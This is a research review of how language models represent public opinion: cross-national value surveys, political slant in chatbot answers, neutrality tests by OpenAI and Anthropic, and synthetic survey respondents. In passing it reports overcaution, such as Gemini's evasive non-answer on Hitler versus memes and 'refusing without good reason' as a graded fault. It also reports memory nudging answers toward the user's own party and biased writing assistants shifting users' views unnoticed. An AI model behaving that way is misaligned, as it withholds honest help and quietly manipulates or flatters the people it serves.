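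In Asia, Shankar and colleagues concluded that models represent opinion on most social issues well but do worse on religion. On the OpinionQA measure, GPT-4o mini scored 0.95 on non-religious questions and 0.90 on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same. Their more detailed results weaken this conclusion. The reported scores for non-religious questions are identical to those for questions on government and politics, which the models matched best. GPT-4o mini did worse on questions about traits such as age and education (0.89) than on religion, and Gemini scored about the same on the remaining non-religious questions as on religion. Both models were slightly closer to the public on religious questions when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The evidence for a special problem with religion is weaker in Asia than in Europe, and it concerns older or smaller models.

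The largest recent comparison suggests that many models do not closely resemble the population of any country. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, converted the World Values Survey answers of about 95,000 people into scores on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. They did the same for 106 models and measured the distances between the score distributions. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest country.

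Most of the leading models came closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. About one respondent in ten belonged to this type, the rarest of the five that Zhang and colleagues identified. This fits the earlier finding that models lean towards self-expression, since a model can be closer to Sweden than to Bulgaria and still lie outside the range of both.

The study's design may exaggerate the distance between the models' answers and people's. Zhang and colleagues averaged each model's answers over 625 unusual scenarios, which varied circumstances such as economic hardship and social pressure. Survey respondents answered without any scenario, and the scenarios shifted the models' answers in the study.

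### Asking in another language

If a model's training text in each language reflects the opinions of the people who wrote it, asking a question in Arabic should produce answers closer to those of Arabic speakers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* with 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. For each language, they measured how far each model's answers were from those of people interviewed in that language, first asking the model in English and then in the language itself. All the figures below are distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

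| Model | From speakers, asked in English | From speakers, asked in their language | Between the model's two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.309 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.359 | 0.348 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.128 |

The answers changed noticeably with the language, but only Gemini's moved closer to the speakers' own, and by very little. Qwen3's moved further away. The study recorded one answer per question and prompt, so a difference as small as GPT-5.4's could be due to chance. Still, the results don't suggest a general improvement.

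The models contained relevant information that changing the language did not bring out. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a named country would answer, the distance between its answers and those of that country's respondents fell from 0.343 to 0.270. Telling it only that the user came from the country reduced the distance to 0.336.

Other studies found some benefit from translation. Liu, Kaneko and Chu's 2025 comparison, as reported by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found a modest improvement when the prompt was in the country's language, but too small to offset the advantage of Western countries. Shankar and colleagues found lower Jensen–Shannon divergence with local languages in Sri Lanka and Taiwan, and the same was true in South Korea. The studies may disagree because a prompt in Sinhala or Korean points to a single country, while one in Spanish or Arabic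 could come from many. No study has tested this directly, and the studies also differ in their models, questions and measures.

The language of the prompt also affects free text. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, they placed the neutral passages on a line from the opposing passages to the supporting ones. About 12 percent of the variation in these positions was systematic, and the rest came from differences between prompts within the same language and topic. Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation and the model for 12 percent.

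The effect of a language varied by topic, so no language pushed the models consistently in one direction. The effects matched known cultural differences between the language communities no better than chance. All the models received the same translated phrases, so the effects may come partly from the wording of the translations rather than from the languages. Measurements of a model's opinions in English therefore do not carry over to other languages, and translating the questions does not replace comparing the model's answers with those of the people concerned.

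### The size of the gaps

The distance between a model and people in general can be large compared with the distances between groups of people. In OpinionQA, each of the 60 American groups was closer to the whole public than any model was, and Zhang and colleagues found that most models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other. Part of this distance can come from a model's answers varying less than a population's, but in Zhang and colleagues' data, about 92 percent of the squared distance came from a difference in average values.

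The differences between human groups in how well they match a model are much smaller. Even the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a step on a five-point question. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is nearly twice as large, at 0.164, although the tendency to choose middle answers may account for some of it. A small average gap can also hide large disagreements on a few questions, such as whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt children. Wightman and colleagues don't report how closely pairs of respondents match each other, so we cannot tell from their study whether a typical European agrees more with a model or with another European.

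No study has repeated the 2023 comparison with current models and the same questions, so it is uncertain whether the overall gap has narrowed. Zhang and colleagues' results show little sign of narrowing among OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.08 from the average of all respondents and GPT-5 was 0.97 from it, while the average distance between people was 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 was much closer to that human figure, at 0.61, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest from it of the leading models they list, at 1.51.

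The better match with educated, wealthy and less religious people appeared in OpenAI's post-trained models in 2023 and again in models from four companies in 2026. The poor match with older people is now less consistent across models. That change could reflect newer training methods, or the switch from American to European respondents and from Pew's questions to those of the European Social Survey.

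## Political slant in what chatbots write

When people ask a chatbot to explain tariffs, compare two candidates or draft a letter to a newspaper, it answers in paragraphs. The slant of a paragraph depends on which arguments it includes, how much room each gets and how strongly the wording supports them, so measuring slant requires reading and judging the text. Some researchers ask ordinary readers from both parties to do this. Others use a second language model, and may then compare the judged texts with the positions of political parties.

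### Readers from both parties

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of slant (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, readers' ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

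One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because execution allows no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers covered both sides more fully, and readers saw less slant and trusted them more.

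Democrats also saw a left slant, so Republican hostility to technology companies can't fully explain the result. Readers still judge slant by their own idea of the centre and may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. Westwood and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions that are mainly about values. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat for every new model.

The Washington Post built on this research with a smaller test in June 2026. It asked chatbots for 30-word answers, with personalisation off, and a reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) gives the percentages. The last column subtracts the left-only share from the right-only share.

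| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 80 | 3 | 17 | −77 |
| DeepSeek | 70 | 7 | 23 | −63 |
| Gab | 50 | 3 | 47 | −47 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 43 | 0 | 57 | −43 |
| SpaceX (Grok) | 40 | 33 | 27 | −7 |
| Google (Gemini) | 7 | 0 | 93 | −7 |

ChatGPT's 3 percent was a single answer, so the test had about 30 questions, and Claude and Grok differ by one answer in the first column. Schorr describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced. Gemini nearly always gives both sides in each answer, but Grok usually gives one side, and its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancel out only over many questions.

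The word limit may have made some models look more one-sided than they would in a longer answer, although Gemini usually covered both sides within it. The results also depend on one reporter's judgment of what counts as left and right.

### Models as judges and parties as the yardstick

Human readers can't score a hundred thousand texts, so larger studies use a model as the judge. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as a speech, a blog post or a policy brief. Each combination had neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 across six models.

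Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into five categories, from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, and put refusals in a sixth. The researchers scored the five categories from +2 to −2 and averaged the scores. For example, when given the neutral prompts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and refused three times. Without the refusals, its position is (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

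The voter guides also gave the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52, while the furthest party from each model was 1.78 to 1.92 away. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), places most of the models' answers towards the middle of Swedish politics and describes Grok as the exception. Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, as to the Social Democrats. It strongly supported making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models averaged about zero.

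A model that tends to agree with proposals can score near the middle on this measure without writing balanced text, because the proposals come from both sides. In response to neutral prompts, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. On average, the five models other than Grok supported a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which is a conservative demand. The tendency to agree may also affect results on the Political Compass Test.

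The way distance is measured also affects the results for GPT, which wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the proposals. The researchers coded every party's position as ±1 or ±2, so a perfectly balanced text, scored at zero, is at least one point from every party. It is closest to the party with the mildest answers, whichever side that party is on.

Using a model as the judge introduces its own errors. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content. The judge in the Swedish study had the easier task of deciding whether a text supported a stated proposal. Bruinsma and colleagues have also prepared 540 texts for two people to code as a check, but the coding is unfinished.

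### Left-leaning in one study, centrist in another

The American studies found that most models lean left, and the Swedish study put most of them near the middle. Both findings can be right, partly because the political centre differs between the two countries. A text in favour of high taxes and generous welfare leans left in the United States but may be moderate in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in an American study with a similar set-up, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. That study compared the models with only two parties, while the Swedish study used eight, several of them between the extremes.

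The measured slant also depends on the questions. Each Swedish prompt named a proposal, and many of the proposals came from the right, such as lower taxes and harsher sentences. An open question about the death penalty instead leaves the model to choose a side. The scoring method can also change the result. In the Post's test, Grok looks balanced if we average its answers, but one-sided if we count how many of them gave both sides.

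A left–right score does not capture every kind of slant. A study by Meta's Oversight Board found chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026).

### What users see in their own accounts

Most of these tests query the model through a developer interface rather than through the chatbot people use. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo used this method to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that the test did not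 reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

An audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy supports that objection for explicit recommendations. In the last days before the election, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked political questions through their own accounts. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

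The audit's main purpose was to measure the effect of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so that the researchers could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being shown the memory setting.

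Two answers written without memory differed somewhat in slant, and turning memory on for one of them widened the gap by about 0.1 points on this scale. On average, memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The difference came from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. The effect is small, and the researchers describe the figures as preliminary. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss some personalisation. An audit that used one blank account would miss the effect, and one that averaged the answers given to Democrats and Republicans would largely cancel it out.

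### Rules and tests for neutrality

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. The models must be truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its model's instructions, specifications or test results.

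The order does not define how to measure slant or set a limit on it, and leaves the details to guidance from the White House budget office. Its ban on intentional bias is hard to apply to slant that nobody intended. The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left, so people who disagree about that cause are likely to disagree about whether the order is neutral.

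Developers have written tests of their own. The one in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
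- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

On a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Emotional liberal questions made answers less neutral than emotional conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure does not measure how often political answers are slanted.

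Anthropic tests whether a model helps both political sides equally. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, says that Anthropic reported 99 percent for three of its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site could not find out how many pairs or which grader Anthropic had used.

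A model can score high on paired requests and still slant its ordinary answers, because each paired request names the side the model should support. The Post's test named no side, and 43 percent of Claude's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Anthropic's test also covers mainly American topics and only single exchanges, while OpenAI's excludes answers that rely on web search. Neither company scores factual accuracy as part of political bias.

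Hall, one of Westwood's co-authors, objects in *AI's Political Architecture* to companies using their own models as graders, because a grader may share the slant it is supposed to detect. He also reports that models' ratings often differ from those of American readers. Anthropic tried GPT-5 as a second grader, and it agreed with Claude on 92 percent of the pairs, compared with 85 percent agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. This shows that the two models apply the instructions consistently, but they could still share a bias. Some of their disagreements came from how they defined fairness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only called the issue complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down.

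### Parties, public opinion and facts

Even a perfect grader would need a definition of neutrality. Suppose two parties disagree about a new tax and 70 percent of the public supports it. An answer balanced between the parties gives each side half the space, while one that reflects public opinion gives supporters more. If the opponents' main argument rests on a false figure, an accurate answer has to point this out, and some readers will see that as taking sides. Balance is also harder to define when there are more than two parties. Three of Sweden's eight parties support a third legal gender and five oppose it, so giving each party equal space would produce a text that is mostly against the proposal.

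Readers' judgements of slant are not a sufficient test of an answer either. Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted, but such answers can still be wrong or evasive. In 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, a failure Google quickly corrected. Hall recommends that models set out the competing views when a question depends on values, and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Someone still has to decide which questions depend on values and which have overwhelming evidence, and many political disputes are partly about this distinction.

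### Effects on readers

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on how the question is asked, according to CITP Blog. Experiments indicate that what these people read can change their views. Bruinsma and colleagues cite two, by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which biased writing assistants shifted their users' attitudes, sometimes without the users noticing.

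People's opinion of the chatbot also affects how far it persuades them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Those who had read a short message saying the chatbot was biased against their party changed their minds less than a neutral control group. The experiment tested an accusation of bias rather than biased answers, but it suggests that slanted answers persuade less when readers recognise the slant as hostile. The slant in the Princeton audit would be harder to recognise, since it lay in emphasis and leaned towards the user's own party. Such a slant seems more likely to reinforce people's views than to change them.

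These experiments do not show how much ordinary use changes opinions. An assistant built to push one view has a much stronger influence than one whose answers shift by a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Hall thinks it is still unclear whether chatbots affect political attitudes more or less than other media.

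## Less disagreement than in a real population

A model can match the public's average answer and still leave out most of the disagreement behind it. In the simplest case, the model almost always gives the most common answer, like the model that nearly always answered "a great deal" to the gun question. Suppose 100 people rate a policy from 1 to 5, and 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 of them choose the five ratings in order. A model that always answers 3 matches their average but leaves out the ratings that 60 of them chose.

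A model can also misjudge the differences between groups. Suppose a public has equal numbers of townspeople and villagers, and 60 percent of them support a new road. All three models in this table get the total right:

| Percent in favour | Townspeople | Villagers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model that draws the groups too alike | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model that stereotypes the groups | 25 | 95 | 60 |
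| Model that swaps the groups | 70 | 50 | 60 |

Finally, attitudes can be more strongly correlated in a model's answers than in real people's. Suppose half the public supports higher taxes and half supports stricter gun laws. Of 100 real people, 30 support both, 30 support neither and 40 support only one. Of 100 respondents simulated by a model, 48 support both, 48 support neither and 4 support only one. Both groups split evenly on each question, but the correlation between the two attitudes is 0.2 among the real people and 0.92 among the simulated ones. A campaign looking for people who want stricter gun laws but not higher taxes would find 20 in the first group and two in the second.

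### How synthetic respondents are made

The usual method goes back to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who called the result a "silicon sample". A researcher turns each real survey respondent's record into a role prompt, for instance a married 52-year-old woman in Ohio who has a college degree and leans Republican. The model then answers a survey question in that role by choosing one of the options.

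Researchers mainly use synthetic respondents to test whether a model can reproduce the variety in a population, because each one has a real counterpart. They can compare the two samples' averages, spread, differences between groups and correlations between attitudes. Synthetic respondents also appeal to businesses, because surveying people is slow and expensive.

The descriptions themselves can introduce errors. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that personas invented by a model produce systematic biases in election forecasts and opinion surveys. Most of the tests below avoid this problem by copying the traits of real respondents.

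### Answers that bunch together

In an early test in 2023, researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 the traits of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and had it answer as each of them, rating parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied too little. Among people who identified with a party, the gap between their ratings of the two parties had a standard deviation of 31 points in the real survey and 16 in the synthetic one. A researcher using the synthetic data to plan a study of partisan hostility would have concluded that 33 people were enough, when the real data showed that nearly ten times as many were needed.

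The same test examined how ratings varied with traits such as age, race and income. Of the relationships estimated from the synthetic data, 48 percent differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of the ones that differed were in the opposite direction. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) complain in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later researchers have generally cited this test as a success because the averages were close.

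Newer models differ in how they distribute their answers. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models use six traits of each respondent to predict the answers of 340 people in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Seventy percent of the respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all of them would agree, and the variance of its predictions was about a quarter of the real variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions varied more than the real answers because it predicted that 34 percent would disagree. Gemini 3 Flash came close to the real variance, although it put 63 percent of the respondents into one category.

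Predictions based on a few traits normally vary somewhat less than real answers. An ordinary statistical model with the same six traits produced 71 percent of the real variance on this question. The lack of neutral answers is harder to justify. None of the three language models chose the neutral option for more than 5 percent of respondents. Huang and Lee suggest that many people use this option to say that they have no opinion, while a model infers a position from every profile. A synthetic survey may therefore understate how many people have no opinion.

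The collapse in variety was more obvious on questions that allowed several answers. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared 2,000 American adults with synthetic counterparts produced by GPT-5.2. The model never selected 24 of the 77 options on these questions, including one that 40 percent of the people had chosen.

On the 52 questions that allowed only one answer, the shares for each option were off by 14.5 percentage points on average. But the synthetic sample tended to give popular options too small a share and unpopular options too large a share, so it was no more lopsided than the real one. This is possible even if every synthetic respondent gives only its own most likely answer, because different descriptions lead to different answers. How varied the answers are overall then depends on how well the model distinguishes between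 the people described. Morris and Leff work with Verasight, which sells surveys of people and so has an interest in the result, but academic researchers have found similar faults.

### Groups that are too alike or too typical

Models understate how much groups differ in their opinions on climate change. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, gave six models the profiles of 978 respondents to a national survey and compared the models' answers to 20 questions with the respondents' own. The models overstated the concern of less concerned groups and understated that of more concerned groups. They also seemed to assume that men and women differ in the same way in every racial and ethnic group. The assumed difference matched the answers of White and Hispanic Americans, but Black men and women differed in another way.

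Models can also exaggerate disagreement between political parties. Shor and colleagues tested 18 models on a large American election survey and found that they relied heavily on partisan stereotypes and used other traits much less accurately. Their predictions were considerably worse for unusual combinations such as Black Republicans. This weakens the common argument that synthetic respondents could stand in for people pollsters struggle to reach. The findings on climate and party are compatible, because a model can exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans while underestimating those within each party.

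Boelaert and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people, using narrow groups from five countries. The models' answers varied too little between groups, and the groups they represented best changed from model to model and topic to topic. Boelaert and colleagues called this pattern "machine bias". Because the errors do not always favour the same groups, a pollster could not measure them once and correct for them. The result is consistent with the finding that models' default answers tend to be closest to those of educated and less religious people, because the models in this study were answering as members of particular groups.

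da Silva and colleagues reproduced this study and extended it to newer models. For one of the original models, Mixtral, the typical distance between two groups' answers on happiness was only 29 percent of the distance in the survey. Among the newer models, before any further training, 43 of 52 tests showed too little difference between groups and nine showed too much. The exaggeration appeared only on religious attendance and trust.

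They also checked whether the groups that differed most in the survey were the ones that differed most in the model's answers. On a scale where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation, the median result across all tests was 0.06. Only one of the nine tests in which models exaggerated the differences between groups scored above 0.1. The models in those tests responded strongly to the descriptions, but mostly placed the differences between the wrong groups.

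### Attitudes that hang together

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. It estimates how strongly each attitude correlates with every other, and then how much of the total variation a single underlying dimension could explain. In the example of taxes and gun laws, one dimension explains 60 percent of the variation among real people and 96 percent in the model's answers.

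The models' attitudes were much more closely linked to one another than people's were. Controlling for the traits in the role prompts weakened these links far more for the models than for people, which suggests that the models derive many attitudes from the same few traits. The models also gave too much weight to the main dimension of opinion and did not reproduce weaker patterns that cut across it.

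The usual procedure may contribute to this. Verasight, for example, sends the model each question in a separate request, so only the description of a synthetic respondent can connect that respondent's answers. Real people's attitudes also reflect experiences, friendships and chance events that no short description contains. A synthetic survey can therefore be accurate on each question and still give a poor estimate of how many people hold an unusual combination of views.

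### Where the predictions come close

Synthetic respondents do best on familiar political questions. In Morris and Leff's comparison, the average error was 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests and 3.4 points on whether capitalism works for the average American, but 30 points on people's experiences of inadequate medical care. The role prompts included each person's 2024 vote, which predicts views on protests much better than it predicts experiences of medical care.

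*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that Verasight built later. Verasight drew 1,000 people from census records, used statistical models to assign them political attitudes, and had GPT-5.4 estimate how likely each person was to give each answer. The results were within 2.1 points of real surveys on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. These errors are close to the normal variation between polls of that size. The error was 12.8 points on awareness of events in Venezuela that happened after the model's training.

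Even this system was less accurate for each party than for the whole population. Across 16 questions, its average error was 6.6 points for the population, 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model put both parties too close to an even split. The population error was smaller because the parties' errors were in opposite directions and partly cancelled. Some of the error may come from the sample, since the researchers predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which could produce combinations that are rare in real people.

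Asking a model for the distribution of opinion in a group may recover the spread better than having it role-play individual members. Gong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions and 20 groups defined by race, sex and ideology, and compared the results with a survey of about 60,000 Americans. Asking for percentages gave a more accurate distribution than 20 role-played answers in 77 percent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. On average, the standard deviation was 0.42 too small for the role-played answers, often because all 20 were identical, and 0.04 too large for the stated percentages. The question and the group partly predicted the errors in the stated percentages.

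Role-play did better than stated percentages in some cases where nearly everyone in a group agreed, because the percentages tended to show too much disagreement. A forecast for one question also cannot show which combinations of views people hold, or how they would answer a follow-up question. Forecasts can also be wrong. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined nine model set-ups that had predicted opinions of Kamala Harris during the 2024 presidential campaign. All nine overestimated the share of voters with a favourable view of her, typically by 10 to 15 points, and internet access did not consistently help.

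The strongest evidence that models can predict people's preferences to some extent comes from an experiment with invented biographies. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves, and GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. Two people given the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time, while the model agreed with a person about two thirds of the time. The model could not have copied the survey results, because they were unpublished when it made its choices.

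When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, the values it gave for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work, measured in income, were within 50 percent of the human estimates. Reasoning improved its predictions of people's choices but made these values less accurate.

The model predicts a person's choices better than another person does, partly because its own choices vary less. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, for a typical pair of lives, 80 percent of people truly prefer one and 20 percent the other, and that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference 86 to 92 percent of the time. Someone in the minority predicts a randomly chosen person's preference poorly, and people also choose inconsistently. A model that usually sides with the majority largely avoids both problems, but it does not represent the minority.

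A model can also predict national figures accurately without reproducing the disagreements within any country. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), for example, concerns the national gap between actual and perceived public support for climate action in 125 countries.

### What role prompts change

Role prompts help on average. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 20 questions from each of four American and German surveys. They compared prompts that gave five facts about each respondent with prompts that described no particular person. The descriptions brought the opinion distributions closer to the real ones, and the results were best on questions that divided people. Without descriptions, the models did better on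 questions where most people agreed, which would be expected if they usually give the majority's answer.

Facts most closely linked to the answer in existing survey data worked better than facts the models selected as important. This is a practical difficulty, because the method works best when researchers already have survey data on the same question or a similar one.

Giving the model more detail about each person does not reliably improve the results further. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and in another version added eight answers about attitudes to matters such as money, risk and work. Neither version helped meaningfully. Verasight found that extra information about voters helped on some questions and hurt on others. Increasing the number of synthetic people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8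 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample repeats the model's mistakes.

The order of the facts in a description can matter as well as the facts themselves. When Shor and colleagues gave models the same facts in the same words but in a different order, the models' estimates of public opinion sometimes changed by ten points or more.

Predicting individuals accurately also conflicts with reproducing the disagreement in a population. Suppose 60 of 100 people with the same description answer yes. Predicting yes for all of them is right 60 times but removes the disagreement. Predicting yes at random 60 percent of the time reproduces the split but is right only about 52 times (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

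Huang and Lee found a related conflict in a real survey between matching individual answers and matching the distribution of answers. They rewrote a casual role prompt in the style of a formal survey record. On confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual answers by 0.046, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But it also moved the predicted distribution further from the real one, increasing the Wasserstein distance by 0.036. For GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the formal style brought the distribution closer to the real one. The effects on Claude were small, and its higher agreement score came from a change in the spread and average of its predictions rather than from smaller errors. Still, a developer who tested Claude only on individual agreement would have chosen the prompt that predicted the distribution less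 accurately.

### One model for many people

The same lack of variety affects any system that uses one model to advise or judge many people. Suppose a service recommended to 1,000 people whichever of two lives the majority preferred. If preferences were split as in Abdel Haq and colleagues' typical pair, about 200 of them would be recommended the life they did not prefer. Asking again would rarely change the advice, because GPT-5.4 made the same choice about 92 to 94 percent of the time when it saw a pair twice, compared with 74 percent for people.

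Reviewers who rely on the same model also share its errors. Suppose five reviewers each wrongly reject one sound grant proposal in ten, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject a given sound proposal is one in 100,000. If all five instead rely on one model with the same error rate, and it always gives the same verdict on a proposal, the chance is one in ten. Real reviewers share some prejudices, so the true difference would be smaller, but an applicant who goes to another reviewer usually gets a partly independent judgement.

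Consistency is an advantage when a question has a correct answer and human disagreement is mostly error, but a drawback when people disagree because they value different things, as in some medical dilemmas where models give almost the same answer every time. Adding variety afterwards is difficult. A developer could raise the temperature, but then identical cases would sometimes get different decisions by chance. Role prompts would make the answer depend on traits such as party or sex, and da Silva and colleagues' results suggest that the resulting differences between groups would often not match those in the real population.

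## How training produces the gap, and whether it should be closed

Training text, example conversations, human ratings and developers' rules can each move a model's answers away from the public's. Companies rarely publish enough information to separate these causes, so most of the evidence comes from smaller open models whose training data researchers can inspect or replace.

### The training text

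People who write web pages, news articles and books are not a random sample of the public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the political lean of the text used to train three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models labelled the documents in a random sample from each collection as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. About 5 percent of the pre-training documents had a lean, with between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In tests, the labelling models missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

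The researchers then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' positions on 239 statements from European voter guides. The average correlation was 0.88. This is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because it rests on only eight issues and the pre-training collections correlate with one another at 0.96. Each model's positions would therefore probably also correlate with the text that a different model learned from. Showing that the text causes the lean would require retraining the same model on text with a different lean, which Ceron and colleagues did not do.

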